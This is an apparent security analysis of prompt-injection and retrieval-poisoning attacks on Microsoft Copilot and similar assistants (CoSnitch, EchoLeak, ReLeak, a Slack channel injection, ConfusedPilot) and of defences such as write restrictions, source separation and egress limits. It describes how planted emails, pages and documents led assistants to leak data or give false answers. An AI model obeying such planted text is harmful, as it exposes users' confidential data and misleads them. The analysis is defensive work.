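In August 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a set of flaws in Microsoft Copilot. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall'assistente stesso* explains that the victim had to open a crafted link, so the attack didn't depend on a document in an index. It mainly affected the consumer version of Copilot and used the victim's own access to connected services such as Gmail. A crafted web page could also write instructions into Copilot's memory, and changing the password didn't remove them. Microsoft fixed the flaws on August 18,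 and Varonis found no sign of real attacks.

The lack of evidence of attacks is reassuring but not conclusive. A successful EchoLeak attack would have looked like a broken image to the victim, so few people would have reported one. Microsoft can search its own records for signs of an attack, but outsiders can't check how thorough the search was. Microsoft has caught companies planting promotional claims in assistants' memories, but they were trying to get recommended rather than to steal secrets.

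A fault in Copilot affected real customers in early 2026, but it involved no attacker and no planted text. Many companies label sensitive emails and set rules that stop automated systems from processing them. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Copilot's chat feature ignored those protections for messages in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft detected the problem on January 21 and began deploying a fix in early February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft blamed an error in its code.

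Copilot used each person's read permission here too. In a statement published by the US radio station WFMD, Microsoft said that the user had written the emails. That makes the fault much less serious than a leak to a colleague or an outsider. But a person's permission to read a document doesn't always include permission for an assistant to use it, and the fault broke a promise that Copilot wouldn't process those emails for anyone.

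The reports identify no specific harm to a customer, but the extent of the fault is unclear. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't give the number of organisations or emails affected.

Broader incident counts are hard to interpret. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the main risks of applications built on language models. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for its 2026 list, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection, in which text makes a model behave in ways its developer didn't intend, came first. But a vote by practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking, and prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

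OWASP says security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones are recorded in a public database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That is plausible, but practitioners may also overestimate the risk, and we can't tell which is true from the number of recorded attacks.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote and high in the incident data. Planted documents might have caused some of the incidents in that category. An employee who reports that an assistant gave the wrong travel allowance may not know that somebody forged the source.

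### What other controls would have prevented

The table shows how the three other controls apply to each case. The entries are judgements based on how the attacks worked, since nobody has tested these controls against all of the attacks.

| Case | Restrict who can write | Keep untrusted sources apart | Limit actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sales report in Copilot | Yes, if sales answers use only a folder that managers control | No, if the company trusts all staff documents equally | No, because the false answer is itself the harm |
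| Post in a public Slack channel | No, because every member can post | Yes, if answers leave out channels the user hasn't joined | Yes, if answers can't contain links to outside sites |
| Outside email (EchoLeak and ReLeak) | No, because anyone can send an email | Yes, if answers about internal files leave out outside email | Yes, if the limit covers every way out |
| Copilot's 2026 fault | No | No | No |

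Restricting write access works best for questions that have an official answer. A company can let everyone edit its wiki but answer questions about travel allowances only from a folder that the finance department controls. A forged policy elsewhere would then not affect those answers, though someone who stole a finance account could still plant one in the folder. Restricting write access is less useful for questions such as how a team solved a problem last year, because the best source may be a page that anyone could have edited.

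Separating sources is the most direct defence against planted email. *EchoLeak* proposes grouping sources by how much the company trusts them and answering from one group at a time. The assistant would use internal sources by default and outside ones only when the user asks for them. It could then summarise a supplier's email, but would have trouble checking whether the supplier's quote fits the project budget, because that requires both the email and an internal file.

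Separation also has to exclude the places where the attacker can write. Leaving out channels that the user hasn't joined would have stopped the Slack attack as PromptArmor carried it out, but it wouldn't have stopped the same message posted in a channel that the whole company reads.

A weaker form of separation puts outside text in the prompt but marks it as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that retrieved text sometimes contains instructions the model should follow, for example when an employee asks for a report that follows the company's report-writing guide. Yu and colleagues' tests showed that models also don't reliably obey such warnings.

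Limits on the assistant's actions work even if the planted text fools the model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. Removing the way out often restricts the assistant least, because it can still read everything and answer questions about it. This also amounts to enforcing Bell and LaPadula's write rule, under which a program that has read confidential files may not send anything to a less protected place.

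ReLeak shows that blocking links and images in answers would not have been enough, because data could still have left through the file-processing service and the code environment. A company using such a product can't find all of these routes, so it depends on the vendor to block outgoing requests by default and allow only the few that people need. Asking users to approve each outgoing request could also help, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading.

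*EchoLeak* includes a table of which defences would stop each step of the attack, but its ratings deserve little weight. The paper says in one place that the ratings come from tests and in another that there were no experiments. It also says that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, yet the table rates an internal-only default as failing to stop the final leak.

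Narrower read permissions would have reduced the damage from these leaks. EchoLeak could expose only what the victim had permission to read, so an employee with access to 50 files poses a much smaller risk than one with access to 50,000. But narrower permissions protect only secrets. The sales director in the ConfusedPilot test needed to read sales reports, so a narrower permission that let him do his job would also have let him read the false one.

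Limits on actions don't help with false answers either, but better source lists might. The first attempt to mislead with a false sales report failed because Copilot showed the genuine report beside it. The later attacks could hide a source because the planted text influenced which sources the answer cited. Ordinary code could instead list every document that went into the prompt, along with the account that uploaded it, and no instruction in a document could change that list. Employees would still have to read the list, and a long one under every answer is easy to ignore.

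None of the three controls would have prevented Copilot's 2026 fault, because the company's labels and rules were already in place and Copilot's code failed to apply them. A customer could have caught the fault by regularly asking Copilot about test emails that carry a confidential label, including some in Drafts and Sent Items.

### How OWASP's guidance compares

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers both secrecy and integrity. For secrecy, it recommends indexes that enforce permissions and strict partitions between user groups. For integrity, it recommends checking documents for hidden text and poisoning, and accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. It also recommends labeling data and keeping immutable search logs. The entry cites ConfusedPilot.

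Accepting data only from trusted sources is close to Biba's strict rule and has the same drawback. OWASP's example of a poisoned document is a job application containing an instruction in hidden white text for the model to recommend the candidate. An employer can't accept applications only from people it already trusts. For this case, OWASP recommends using software to detect hidden text and checking every document before it enters the index. Those measures should catch white text on a white background but are less likely to catch an email like EchoLeak's, which read as a normal request.

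OWASP recommends partitions that separate groups of users, not partitions that separate trusted writers from untrusted ones. In EchoLeak, the same employee had access to both the email and the confidential files, so a partition between employees would have made no difference. The entry also doesn't recommend limiting what the assistant may do after a search, although such limits would have been one of the best defences against EchoLeak and the Slack attack.

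OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August. The edition's advice on prompt injection is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go. Invicti reports that the scope of the entry on vectors and embeddings is unchanged. A team that secures its retrieval index using only that entry would miss the advice on prompt injection.
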